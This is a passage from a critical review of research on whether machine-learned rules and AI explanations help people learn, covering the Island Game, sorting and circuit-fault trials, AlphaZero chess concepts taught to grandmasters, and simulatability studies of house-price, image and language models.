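Ai and colleagues then compare the effort of applying the machine's rule with that of applying a solution that uses as few predicates as possible, which for this game is MIGO's rules. For one-move wins, MIPlain and MIGO have the same rule, which is to make a move and check whether it wins, so the effort is equal and the window predicts no benefit. For two-move and three-move wins, MIPlain's rule takes less effort because the player counts instead of looking ahead.

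However, counting takes people effort, and the measure excludes any work done inside a basic predicate. Checking that X has two pairs counts as 13 symbols (the predicate, the board, the letter x and the number 2), although a person has to look through three islands and five resources to find out. The training screen helped by showing Blue's pairs in bold. Without such help, the real saving may be smaller than the measured one.

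| Kind of win | Clauses in the rule | Cheaper than MIGO's rule? | What the window predicts | Result for the 58 crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No | No benefit | No benefit found |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Benefit possible | Explained group ahead after training (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Harm | Explained group fell after training (p = 0.005) |

### Does the window explain the results?

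All three results fit, but the fit is partly built in. To apply the window, one needs to know n, and Ai and colleagues estimated it from the same study. Thirty of the crowdworkers and a separate group of 13 students wrote down the strategy behind six of their own moves, and the researchers chose wrong or hesitant moves first. When describing three-move wins, few crowdworkers mentioned more than one of the rule's conditions about pairs, and few students mentioned more than two. Ai and colleagues take this to mean that the crowdworkers could handle two clauses and the students four. (A poster by Ai and colleagues uses the limit of four for the crowdworkers' results, which makes no difference to a rule of seven clauses.)

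The researchers derived a limit from people's trouble describing three-move wins, then used it to predict that people would play three-move wins badly. A fairer test would estimate n on one task and use it to predict results on another. Written answers are also a doubtful guide to what people can comprehend, because a crowdworker at the end of an hour-long session may write only a few words about a move even if they understand it well.

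The researchers graded the answers from 0 to 4 according to how fully they covered the machine's rule. A good answer had to mention every condition in the right order or give a correct causal explanation. Nobody gave a good answer about a three-move win. For two-move wins, Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's descriptions. Among the crowdworkers, 2 of 37 answers were good with explanations and 1 of 33 without. The students did better, with 9 good answers out of 23 with explanations and 1 out of 9 without. If every student answer had come from a different person, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in eight. The answers came from only 13 students, so the evidence is weaker still.

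It is also unclear why the number of possible rules should matter to someone who has been shown the right one. The connection is well established for a machine that learns from examples. *Logical reduction of metarules* cites a theorem that a learner makes fewer errors when it searches a smaller space, provided the space contains the correct answer. But an explanation is supposed to spare the learner that search. Ai and colleagues reply that people learned only part of the three-move rule, and that this partial knowledge hurt them.

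The position at the start of the worked game shows why partial knowledge might not be enough to cause harm. X has seven free squares to choose from, and six of them create exactly one pair. Three of those six (the centre, the top right and the bottom left) lead to a forced win, and none of the other squares do. Someone who remembered only "get one pair" and chose at random among the moves that qualify would be right half the time, compared with three times in seven for someone who chose at random among all the squares. The remembered fragment is therefore only slightly better than nothing. For it to do harm, it would have to displace something better, such as an intuition about good squares that the self-learners went on using. Alternatively, reading the long explanations may have taken attention away from the examples, or people may have tried to apply the two-pair rule a move too early.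 The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Ai and colleagues give one example of a player who misunderstood the lessons. They had Metagol infer a strategy from a single move, in which the player blocked the opponent on one island while an immediate win was available on another. The researchers suggest that a machine could use such inferences to find a learner's mistakes and tailor the next explanation to them.

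The trial also varied the task and the explanation together. Three-move wins have the longest rule, but they are also the hardest positions, so the length of the rule may not be what mattered. Giving different people different explanations of the same positions could separate the two. MIGO's rule for two-move wins would be a good test because it is correct but requires the player to look ahead. If the window is right, only people who receive MIPlain's rule instead should improve.

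The evidence for the limit on mental work is even weaker, since it consists of a null result. Ai and colleagues found no significant benefit on one-move wins and count this as confirmation that rules that take a lot of mental work to apply do not help. But a trial with 29 people per group can easily miss a modest benefit. A simpler explanation is that everyone already knew how to win, so telling them to complete a line added nothing.

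The student sample was too small to serve as an independent check. All 13 students were taking a course in cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg. Several others left during the experiment, which made the groups unequal, with four people in the self-learning group and nine in the explained group. After the selection on initial scores, two and seven remained. Ai and colleagues report no explanatory effect for the students, but elsewhere in the same discussion they cite the charts for both samples as evidence of harm on three-move wins.

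The lead author, Ai, later took a more cautious view of the theoretical work, calling it "preliminary" in a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*. The original paper had already proposed a way to make a difficult rule easier to learn, by dividing it into short sub-goals and teaching the simplest ones first. The three-move rule would be a natural candidate for this, since it contains the whole two-move rule, which people seem to have learned.

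## Later teaching trials: sorting, circuit faults and chess

After the Island Game, Ai and colleagues tested their proposed remedy for difficult rules, which was to teach the simpler part first. They switched to sorting, which contains a simpler task that people can learn separately.

### Fruit on a balance

Merge sort is a standard computer method for putting a list in order. It joins short sorted lists into longer ones until only one list remains. To merge two sorted lists, the program compares their first items, moves the smaller one to a new list, and repeats. When either list runs out, the rest of the other can follow without any more comparisons. With six numbers it goes like this:

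```
start            4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1
after round 1    4 6 | 2 5 | 1 3
after round 2    2 4 5 6 | 1 3
after round 3    1 2 3 4 5 6
```

A version of Metagol learned rules for both merging and sorting. It needed three rules for sorting if it already had the rules for merging, and five if it did not.

The researchers hid the numbers behind pictures of fruit, because visible numbers would have made the task too easy. Each fruit had a letter and an unknown weight, and participants could compare two fruits only by weighing them on an on-screen balance. In the merging lesson, participants chose between two ways of combining two short rows of fruit that were already in order. In the sorting lesson, they put a jumbled row of fruit in order. They also saw how many weighings a robot had needed and were encouraged to use fewer.

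The trial had a two-by-two design. Half the participants learned merging first and half learned sorting first, and only some in each half received explanations of merging. This lets researchers measure the effects of lesson order and explanations separately, and check whether explanations help more in one order than in the other.

After each merging question, the explained groups saw pictures and text that went through the right and wrong answers step by step. The text might point out that fruit C goes before fruit B because C is lighter. The other groups learned whether they had answered correctly but saw blank boxes in place of the explanation. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, because it would have shown how merging worked to people who had not yet reached that lesson.

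All four groups finished with the same sorting test. Each answer's score measured how closely its order matched the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. Putting the heaviest of six fruits third and leaving the others in the right order scored 0.66. A fully reversed order scored 0.5.

### Merging first helped

Ai and colleagues recruited 124 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They analysed results from only the 79 whose scores on a short abstract reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 19 or 20 people in each group.

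People who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and would be close to 1 if lesson order made no difference. The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and did not add to the benefit of learning merging first. But with about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the trial would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

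The researchers had predicted that explanations would not help with merging because, under their cognitive window, the machine's rule for merging saves no mental work compared with the simplest solution. They count a null result as confirmation, as they did for one-move wins in the Island Game.

They explain the effect of lesson order by the number of programs a learner would have to search. A learner who knows how to merge needs three clauses for sorting, built from eight predicates, which amounts to 8³ = 512 possible programs. Without that knowledge, the learner needs five clauses built from six predicates, or 6⁵ = 7,776 possible programs. The sorting rule should therefore be easier to find after a lesson on merging.

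However, the result may partly reflect how recently people had practised sorting. People who learned merging first took the sorting test after only a short break from the sorting lesson, while those who learned sorting first had the merging lesson in between, which gave them more time to forget. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are hard to eliminate in a trial about order, but they could have reduced the problem by giving the merging-first groups an unrelated task, as long as the merging lesson, before the test.

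### Which methods people used

The researchers inferred how people sorted by comparing each participant's weighings with those that 24 computer programs would make on the same fruit. They counted a match if the person and the program compared similar pairs in a similar order. For each group, they reported the method whose use had grown most between the lesson and the test.

| Group | Method that grew most | Share of answers, lesson → test | People who used it at least once, lesson → test |
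|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, explained | Quick sort: divide the fruit into lighter and heavier than one chosen fruit, then repeat | 17.5% → 23.8% | 7 → 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, not explained | Merge sort | 2.5% → 10.0% | 2 → 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, explained | Dictionary sort: find each fruit's place in a sorted row by repeated halving | 5.0% → 13.8% | 4 → 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, not explained | Insertion sort: put each fruit into its place in a growing sorted row | 18.4% → 24.3% | 7 → 18 of 19 |

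Ai and colleagues report significant changes in every group except the third. But their significance tests use the last column, and the sorting lesson had four questions while the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances in the test to use a given method at least once. If every answer had a 17.5% chance of looking like quick sort and nobody changed their approach, the share of people who used it at least once would still rise from about 54% in four answers to 79% in eight. The observed rise for quick sort, from 35% to 65%, is hardly larger. The second-last column is a fairer comparison, and its changes are modest.

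The groups given explanations did not adopt merge sort, the method that the explanations should have made easiest. It accounted for 10% of test answers from people who learned merging first without explanations, and 2.5% from those who learned it first with explanations. The researchers suggest that the explanations taught the more general idea of avoiding unnecessary comparisons, which people then used in quick sort and dictionary sort. Quick-sort answers in the first group also scored higher than the group's other answers, at 0.83 against 0.73 (p = 0.043).

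That comparison doesn't show that explanations helped. The gap between insertion-sort answers and the other answers was largest in the group that had no explanations and learned sorting first, where the averages were 0.88 and 0.64. In every group, many of the other answers matched no known method. Some of these probably came from people who weighed fruit haphazardly, and anyone who follows a recognisable method will tend to score higher than they do.

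Weighting the published averages by how often people used each method also gives a rough overall score for each merging-first group, about 0.75 with explanations and 0.83 without. The difference was not significant, but if the explanations had improved sorting, the group that received them should have scored higher.

Nevertheless, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* lists the sorting trial among those that met Michie's standard, and says that its explanations supported people in rediscovering merge sort. The trial's results do not support this. The explanatory effect was not significant for either task, and the use of merge sort rose significantly only among people who had received no explanations. The trial does offer some evidence for teaching merging before sorting, which a teacher can do without a machine's explanation.

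### Finding the most useful test

In the sorting trial, as in the Island Game, the researchers turned logical rules into English using templates they wrote themselves, which takes expert effort for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* describes an attempt to have language models put the rules into English instead, for a lesson on finding faults in electrical circuits.

Suppose that eight gates connect a battery to a light bulb in a row. The bulb is off because exactly one gate is broken.

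```
battery - 1 - 2 - 3 - 4 - 5 - 6 - 7 - 8 - bulb
```

One can test the circuit by supplying extra power at some point along the row. If power between gates 4 and 5 lights the bulb, the fault is in gates 1 to 4. If the bulb stays dark, the fault is in gates 5 to 8. Either way, four possibilities remain, and two more tests will find the broken gate. A test between gates 1 and 2 could find the broken gate immediately, but seven times out of eight it leaves seven possibilities.

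The best test therefore divides the suspects as evenly as possible. One can measure its value as the expected information in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of suspects in the smaller group.

| Suspects in the smaller group | p | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.54 bits |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.95 bits |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

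Many of the trial's circuits had branches, which made the groups harder to identify. In these circuits, the bulb and every gate need power from all their incoming cables. If a broken gate feeds a second branch that bypasses the test point, the bulb stays dark even with the extra power. A gate therefore belongs in the first group only if all its current passes through the test point on the way to the bulb.

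The ILP system Hopper learned this strategy as five logic programs, each from a single circuit. The first program identifies gates whose current all passes through a given point. The later ones divide the gates into two groups, count them, find the most even division and identify the test that produces it.

Two small coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, then described each program in plain English. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined their descriptions into one explanation. Those two reasoning models and a third, o3-mini, scored the explanations out of ten. People reviewed the highest-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have followed, so the trial is a poor guide to what a current model would write.

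### No overall effect, and a possible benefit for some

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who spent more than two minutes per question on average. Among the 144 who remained, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Both groups that received explanations saw extra highlighting in the feedback, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the text.

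Participants then chose the first test to run in 15 new problems: five on circuits, five on water pipes with one blockage, and five on finding a number in an ordered list. Halving the suspects works in all three domains, but the lessons covered only circuits, so the other two tested whether people could apply the strategy elsewhere. The score for each choice was the information it would yield, relative to the best test available.

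The team had registered its main comparisons in advance, which prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that gives a significant result. In these comparisons, the team found no significant difference among the three groups for circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), so neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect overall.

In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers divided participants by their score on the first problem. Among the 56 who started well, those with expert explanations did much better on circuits than the self-learning group (d = 1.08, or slightly more than one standard deviation; p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). If scores followed a bell curve, an average person with the expert text would have outscored about 86% of the self-learners. The language models' explanations gave people who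 started well no advantage over self-learning (p = 0.75).

An effect that large would matter, but there are reasons to doubt it. The trial had only 56 people in three groups, an average of fewer than 20 per group. Participants also seem to have solved the first problem after the lessons. If so, the explanations could have influenced who counted as starting well, and random assignment would then no longer make the groups comparable.

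The results in the other domains do not form a clear pattern either. For lists, the expert text helped people who started well and read more slowly. For water pipes, the advantage appeared only on difficult problems, among people who started well and read quickly, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). If careful reading makes a short explanation useful, it is hard to see why quick readers would benefit with water pipes. Dividing data in this many ways will often produce a few large differences by chance. To test the finding properly, researchers would have to measure people's skill before the lessons and register the comparison in advance.

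### Long explanations, one of them wrong

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* attributes the failure of the language models' explanations to their complexity. The texts certainly differ in length. For the last lesson, the experts used fewer than 40 words to tell people to compare the two groups for each possible test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model took more than 300. It introduced four tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", before explaining how to use them. These names were a result of the researchers' prompt, which asked for a new name for every relevant rule. (It also asked for a concise explanation.)

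Another problem is that the explanation for the second lesson appears to get the rule backwards. Hopper's program looks for gates that send all their current through the test point, but the language model's text describes gates that receive all their power from it. According to this text, the remaining gates may be faulty "regardless of C's test outcome", where C is the test point. In the row of eight gates, with power supplied between gates 4 and 5, this would leave gates 1 to 4 under suspicion even if the bulb stayed dark, when they must be working.

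The researchers had chosen this text because they considered it correct, after rejecting others that scored well but ignored the circuit's structure. Participants may have learned little because the explanations were long, because one was wrong, or for both reasons. A stronger model might avoid the error but still write explanations that are too long.

### High marks from AI judges

The judges' instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Depth and detail tend to favour longer texts, and none of the criteria measures how much a reader can remember. The judges rated the pipeline's explanations above those from a reasoning model working alone. They also preferred them to the templates from the Island Game and sorting trials, because they considered the templates less accessible and less educational.

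Accurate models can still give bad advice high marks. The advice in one explanation was to count the gates before and after each test point along a single path, which fails in circuits with branches. DeepSeek R1 rated the explanation 8 out of 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated it 6 and o3-mini rated it 9. People caught the error before the trial, which is a good reason to have people check explanations.

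The paper does not report whether the judges preferred the long explanations to the short expert ones that seemed to help some participants. The judges received the expert texts as model answers to mark against, and the paper gives no marks for the expert texts themselves.

The trial shows that a high mark does not guarantee that people will learn, but the paper's broader claim, that such marks do not predict learning, needs more evidence. Participants saw only one generated explanation per lesson, and all three explanations had passed the same selection. To test whether better marks go with better learning, researchers would have to give people explanations with a range of marks, including low ones. They could start with the Island Game, because the judges gave its templates low marks even though the templates may have helped people with two-move wins.

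### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

In all these trials the researchers already knew the strategy they wanted to teach. Michie had hoped that machines would also teach experts things that no human had mastered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

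AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network processes each position in a series of layers. Two of the later layers produce 16,384 numbers each, and Schut and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in these numbers. They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. These positions seemed likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in training.

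For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with weaker lines that it had considered. They then searched for a list of weights, v, that satisfied the following condition at every step:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(weaker)

z is the list of numbers the network computes for a position. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If the network used only three numbers, the preferred line might give (5, 2, 1) and the weaker one (3, 2, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) would score the preferred line 5 and the weaker one 3. The method favours lists of mostly zero weights, so that each list captures as little as possible beyond what distinguishes the lines. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality points the other way. Schut and colleagues call each list of weights a concept.

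Many of these concepts would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Then they compared the network's numbers for AlphaZero's games with those for human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

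### Four grandmasters

The researchers taught the surviving concepts through positions that illustrated them. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept, and each player worked on three or four concepts. The researchers did not tell the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

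In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen later in one line. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

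In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the players, who were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After studying the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
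| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth only slightly. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, but that looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies, and the 13 results came from only four people.

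### What a control group would have added

Every grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions before the second test, so the study didn't measure C(unaided), and the explanatory effect is unknown. Scores on the first set of puzzles can't be used as C(unaided), because by the second set the players had spent hours on unusual positions and might have improved with practice alone. The second set could also have been easier by chance. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but each set had only 12 or so, and a few easy ones would make a visible difference.

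Schut and colleagues also suggest that a player who has seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might learn that the answer is usually a quiet, counterintuitive move, and look for such moves without understanding any particular concept. They think top players are less susceptible to this because they already search for surprising moves. But these players were trying to match AlphaZero's moves, and a general sense of the kind of move it usually chooses would help with that.

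The lesson gave the correct move as well as calculations that justified it, so some of the gain could have come from feedback alone. Feedback may matter a good deal. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that explanations were associated with better joint results mainly where people also learned the correct answers.

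Schut and colleagues did run a control for their software student. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when trained on positions chosen for a concept. They could have made a similar comparison even with four grandmasters, by having each study solutions for half of the concepts and then try new puzzles on all of them. A larger gain on the studied concepts would have been much better evidence that the grandmasters had learned those concepts, and not just how AlphaZero tends to play.

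Matching AlphaZero's move is also not quite the same as playing well. AlphaZero is much stronger than the grandmasters, so its move is usually a good guide, but chess is unsolved and a different move may be just as good. Schut and colleagues report in the earlier version of the paper that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another. They call this "overthinking" and suggest that players fell back on familiar strategies. Players got no credit for mentioning the move, so the scores may understate what they had noticed. The study did not measure whether any of the players later won more games.

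Finally, the grandmasters never received a rule. The method produces weights and example positions but no description in words, and Schut and colleagues deliberately left out written explanations because generated descriptions can fail. On a strict reading, AlphaZero therefore does not reach even Michie's strong level, which requires symbols that people can understand. The researchers later tried to describe the bishop concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They admit that this description may not fully capture the concept, and a chess teacher would have trouble turning it into a lesson without the puzzles.

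## House prices: predicting the model and predicting the outcome

The grandmasters earned a point for choosing AlphaZero's move, which made sense because AlphaZero plays better than they do. Most models make far more mistakes, so someone can learn to predict a model without getting better at the task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested the same people on both skills, using a model that priced New York apartments.

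### One model, four displays

The model multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the floor area in square feet by $1,000, added the results, and adjusted the total by a fixed amount. A second version also used six other features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The researchers built the two versions to give the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one apartment in the trial.

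The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 online workers to five groups of about 250. Four groups each worked with one of the two versions of the model and saw either its multipliers or only its prices. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

After ten practice apartments, the participants with a model went through three steps for each of 12 new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw what it did predict, and then estimated the real selling price. The guess tests simulatability, and the estimate tests performance of the task. The multipliers stayed in view throughout, so the trial tested them as a tool and not as a lesson. These are the average errors for the ten ordinary apartments:

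| Group | Error in guessing the model's price | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, workings shown | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, workings hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, workings shown | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, workings hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | not asked | $331,000 |

Showing people the workings of the two-feature model cut their error in guessing its price by more than a third, a clear success by the standard of simulatability. It did not improve their own estimates, so its explanatory effect on the task was about zero. Seeing the model's price took roughly $100,000 off their average error, whether or not they could see how it was calculated. They would have done even better by copying that price.

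Even the best guessers made large errors. Anyone who had done the sum would have been within $50,000 of the rounded price, so evidently many participants looked at the multipliers but didn't calculate with them.

Of the four groups with a model, the one that saw all eight multipliers had the largest errors in both columns. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after the experiment, but they got the same result when they repeated it with 750 new people and prices divided by ten. It also fits an earlier result. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of supposedly readable models, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

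### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the apartment is. The researchers exploited this with the last two apartments in the test, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced both too high.

For the real apartment, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who could see the model's workings did worse than those who could not (p < 0.001). For the invented apartment, people who saw the workings stayed closer to the model's inflated price (p = 0.003). An invented apartment has no actual sale price, but it's hard to believe that two extra bathrooms would add $700,000. The second experiment replicated both differences.

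The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that a screen full of multipliers may overload people and distract them from the strange layout. They also point to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants could still see their guess of the model's price while they estimated the real one. Those who knew the multipliers could guess the model's inflated price fairly well, and that high figure may have pulled their estimate up. Those who didn't know them apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a more sensible figure in front of them.

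They proposed this account after a third experiment gave a different result. It was designed to measure how far people revise their own prices towards a model's, so 999 people priced all 12 apartments before they heard about any model, then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. The harm from visible workings disappeared. That fits both parts of the account, because people had already studied each layout and the earlier figure in front of them was their own first price. The researchers then tested the account with a fourth experiment, in which 800 people did not guess the model's price and half of them saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible workings did harm again, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain the harm. With the warning, the researchers found no significant difference.

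They take this as support for overload. But a warning that points everyone to the odd apartment would close a gap in noticing it, whatever the cause. Two multipliers are also not much to read. Perhaps people who see "$350,000" beside "bathrooms" accept that a bathroom is worth that much. A general rise in trust seems less likely, since on ordinary apartments people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Every unusual apartment in these experiments had too many bathrooms. Seeing a model's workings might help people catch a different kind of mistake, such as an obviously absurd multiplier.

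A small pilot produced a result closer to what Michie wanted. Participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, and those who had seen the two multipliers on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's (p < 0.001). They had apparently learned the rule, which would probably have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments, because the model beat unaided people there. The researchers wanted first estimates that were not influenced by the model, so they redesigned the experiment to prevent this learning.

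### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Many researchers test only simulatability, and it is easy to test badly. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a short weighted sum, and its display includes an estimate of the model's output. A participant who sees that display for a test case can read off the answer.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) closed this loophole and three others. They explained some cases to people, then tested them on different cases or on altered versions of the same ones. They compared each person's accuracy with and without explanations. They chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that knowing the right answers didn't help people predict the model. They also required a prediction for every case, because a method could otherwise look good by covering only a few easy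 ones.

Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics gave 2,166 answers about two models. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in at least one setting. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points from an average of about 71% (p = 0.014). A method that showed the most similar known case raised accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points from 63% (p = 0.032).

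Even these gains are uncertain. The paper reports 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result among them. Everyone first answered without explanations, so practice could have contributed to the gains, although scores barely changed for several of the methods. The estimates were also imprecise, typically with a margin of about ten points either way, so a method that seemed useless may have helped a little.

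A true explanation can fail to help people predict what a model will do. In one case, the model had rated a review positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient grounds for that rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", and the explanation didn't indicate what the model would do without "bittersweet". Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

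### Where to look and what to look for

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test of saliency maps, with 1,150 online participants. Each person saw images with the model's answers, either with one kind of map or with none, and then predicted the model's answers for new images shown without maps. Because each condition had a separate group, practice could not explain any difference. The accuracies below are averages over three rounds of testing.

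| Images | Without maps | With the best of six kinds of map |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% |

The husky model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and the maps showed this. Three of the six kinds of map significantly helped with the huskies and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. None helped with the foxes.

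Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the highlighted region is an ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to its length or its shape. This matters much more when two foxes look alike than when the clue is snow. Their explanation is plausible, but with only three sets of images it could easily be wrong.

They also compared usefulness with a standard score for faithfulness, which measures how far the model's confidence drops when a program removes the pixels a map marks as important. Some of the maps that scored best on faithfulness were among the least useful. Six kinds of map are too few to establish that faithfulness and usefulness conflict, but here the faithfulness score would have been a poor way for a developer to choose a map.

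### Fat on a plate

A well-controlled simulatability test can still mislead someone who wants to know which explanation leads to better decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in photographed meals. A simulated AI gave answers that were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

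In the proxy task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 different people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| Test | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

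The proxy task alone would have suggested that the two explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the similar meals. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists but were more likely to accept wrong advice when shown them (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it and take the advice.

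The results of the two tests differ less than the paper's title suggests. Average accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly between the explanations either, and the gap appeared only on meals where the AI was wrong. In the proxy task, participants knew the true fat content, so if the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64%, and without a comparison group that saw no explanations, we can't tell why.

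Explanations did seem to help with the real decisions. People who saw only the recommendation got 68% right, and those who also saw an explanation got 74% (p = 0.02), about the same as the AI alone. However, the p-value seems to treat some 2,000 answers as independent when they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw no explanation. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers do report that repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

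### Predicting a language model from its own account

Language models can write out reasons for their answers, which gives simulatability tests a new use. A participant sees a question, the model's answer and perhaps its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave this task to 28 volunteers, using yes-or-no questions and explanations from GPT-4, released in 2023. Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 answers in 700. A gain that small could easily be chance, though the abstract describes a consistent improvement for people. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

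The same paper tested two language models in place of the volunteers. Explanations raised the stronger model's score by about 15 points and the weaker model's by about 31. The models could decline to predict, and the scoring seems to count that as a failure, so part of the gain may have come from the models declining less often. On the questions that people also answered, the model used as a stand-in agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

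This is a problem for a growing body of research that uses only stand-ins for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture as the one it explains, and treats the second model's gains as an approximation of how useful the explanations are to people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that more fluent wording did not reliably help a language model predict another model's answers, and that quoting the most influential sentence worked better than adding individual words. These results might hold for people, but the stand-ins used in the two papers can't establish that.

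The largest such study is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 language models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and then asked five other models to predict each one's answer for a similar patient. They measured the benefit of the explanation as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

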